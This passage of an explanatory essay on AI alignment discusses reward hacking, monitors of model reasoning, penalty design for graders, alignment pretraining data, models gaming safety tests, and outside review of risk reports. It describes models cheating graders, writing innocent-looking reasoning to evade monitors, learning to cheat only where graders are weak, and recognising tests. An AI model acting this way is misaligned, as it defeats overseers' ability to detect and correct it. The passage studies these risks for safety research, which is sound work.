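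Anthropic expects both monitoring models and reducing reward hacking to become harder as models advance. A stronger model can find loopholes that its trainers missed, and it may reveal less while using them. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

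This matters a great deal for OpenAI's plan. Its monitors would have caught the July agents partly because those agents wrote openly about what they were doing. A later model might plan the same attack while writing down little of its reasoning. Training that rewards the reasoning itself can make this worse, since the model may learn to write reasoning that looks innocent. Anthropic tries to avoid such training, but discovered this year that it had accidentally done it in a fraction of its runs.

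One possible answer is that a developer needn't find every loophole, provided that cheating doesn't pay on average. Suppose that an honest attempt at an impossible task earns nothing, a successful cheat earns 1 point, and a cheat that the grader catches costs *p* points. If the grader catches a share *c* of the cheats, cheating earns

(1 − *c*) − *cp*

on average, which is negative once *p* is greater than (1 − *c*)/*c*. If the grader catches half of all cheats, any penalty above 1 point is enough. If it catches a tenth, the penalty has to be above 9.

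Heavy penalties for cheating work only if the model can't tell where the grader is weak. If it can, the penalties will teach it to cheat only there. Anthropic seems to take this risk seriously, since it modified its new classifier for RL environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Heavy penalties also make false accusations more harmful, and OpenAI points out that cheating is hard to define because users sometimes want the model to find a hidden shortcut.

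Even if the cheating stopped, the developer would not know whether the model had become honest or had learned that cheating isn't rewarded in training. The two models would score the same until they were in a situation where cheating was more likely to go undetected.

### The argument for working on data

The case for data work is that it requires little extra training and lowers performance only slightly, and that its effects can survive later training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding good examples lowered average performance across seven standard tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from examples added in the last tenth of pretraining, so a developer could try the method on a model that was already mostly trained. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the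 bad action 9% of the time on the matched questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

A four-point loss matters to a company whose rivals are a few points away, but it is an upper limit for a first attempt. Expense or lost usability can lead a company to leave out a safety measure, as happened with the alignment environments that Anthropic left out of Mythos 5. A company is less likely to leave out a measure that hardly affects the product.

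The evidence that the effect lasts is weaker than the evidence that it takes few resources to produce. The experiment included no reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the effect would survive long training with graders that reward cheating. The model trained on good examples even got slightly worse during post-training. Tice's team attributes this to a mismatch between the two stages: the pretraining documents were about AI deception and power-seeking, whereas the safety examples in post-training mostly taught the model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid abusive language. If that's right, training against misuse can be a poor substitute for training against misalignment.

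For agents trained heavily by reinforcement learning, the balance of the evidence favours putting more effort into objectives than into data. A bad grader keeps producing new bad examples for as long as training lasts, and the cheating may become harder to detect if the developer waits to fix it. The data still deserves attention, because writing good examples takes different skills from repairing graders and would be worth doing even if it only gave the model a better character before reinforcement learning began. For a system that learns mainly by imitation, such as a captioning program, the data should come first.

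### How far good behaviour carries over

Both kinds of work also risk teaching a model to behave well only in situations like those it trained on. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is goal misgeneralisation again, but here the model learns the wrong lesson from the safety training itself.

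In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, invent training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round a model's safeguards. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip and tried to improve the model's scores on public safety tests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

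The two accounts are compatible. Chen's agents worked on faults for which good tests already exist, and a fix for flattery that works on a new test of flattery has not generalised very far. Anthropic admits that before the incidents it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, so agents had no score on such a test to improve. If agents can now repair well-measured faults cheaply, human researchers might do more good by looking for faults that nobody measures.

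Better scores can also mislead. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to game them. A test score is another proxy for good behaviour, and a company under pressure to release a model will optimise for it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, but acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. Three METR researchers reviewed this argument (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training,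 and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

If the risk is low because models have limited ability, that protection weakens as models become more capable, whether their faults come from text or from rewards. This is a strong reason to spend more on varied testing and on tools that don't depend on a model's written output. Lindsey's team used to aim for a full explanation of how neural networks work, but now favours research that could help with safety within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. The team does not yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main defence.

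### Who can act

Ordinary users have the least power over these causes, but people who set tasks for agents can prevent some harm. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task has a solution and to phrase limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open by mistake, "You should not access the internet" is still a clear rule, but "You do not have internet access" is false, and a model may treat it as evidence that whatever it has reached must be a simulation. The same advice would suit a business that gives an agent access to its computers. OpenAI's customers can also turn on a mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before the agent takes them.

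Data suppliers can help most where they know something the developer doesn't. A supplier of synthetic text can record which model wrote it, and a supplier of training tasks can check that each task is solvable and that its grader rejects obvious cheats. People who write about AI on the web have much less influence.

Developers therefore control most of the remedies. Only they can change a reward, rebuild a training environment or train a second model to check whether a repair worked. They also decide how much of the evidence to share.

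Regulators can act without settling which diagnosis is right. The US road safety agency didn't need to know whether Waymo's cars lacked data or had conflicting rules before asking whether the recall had stopped them from passing school buses. It is harder to say what a regulator should measure in language models. Cotra argues that it is premature to talk of auditing and verifying, because companies rarely make claims about risk that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for testing whether a model would try to undermine human control. She would start by making the evidence public.

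A regulator could require outside review, which now depends on a company's consent. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It did neither, but another company might.
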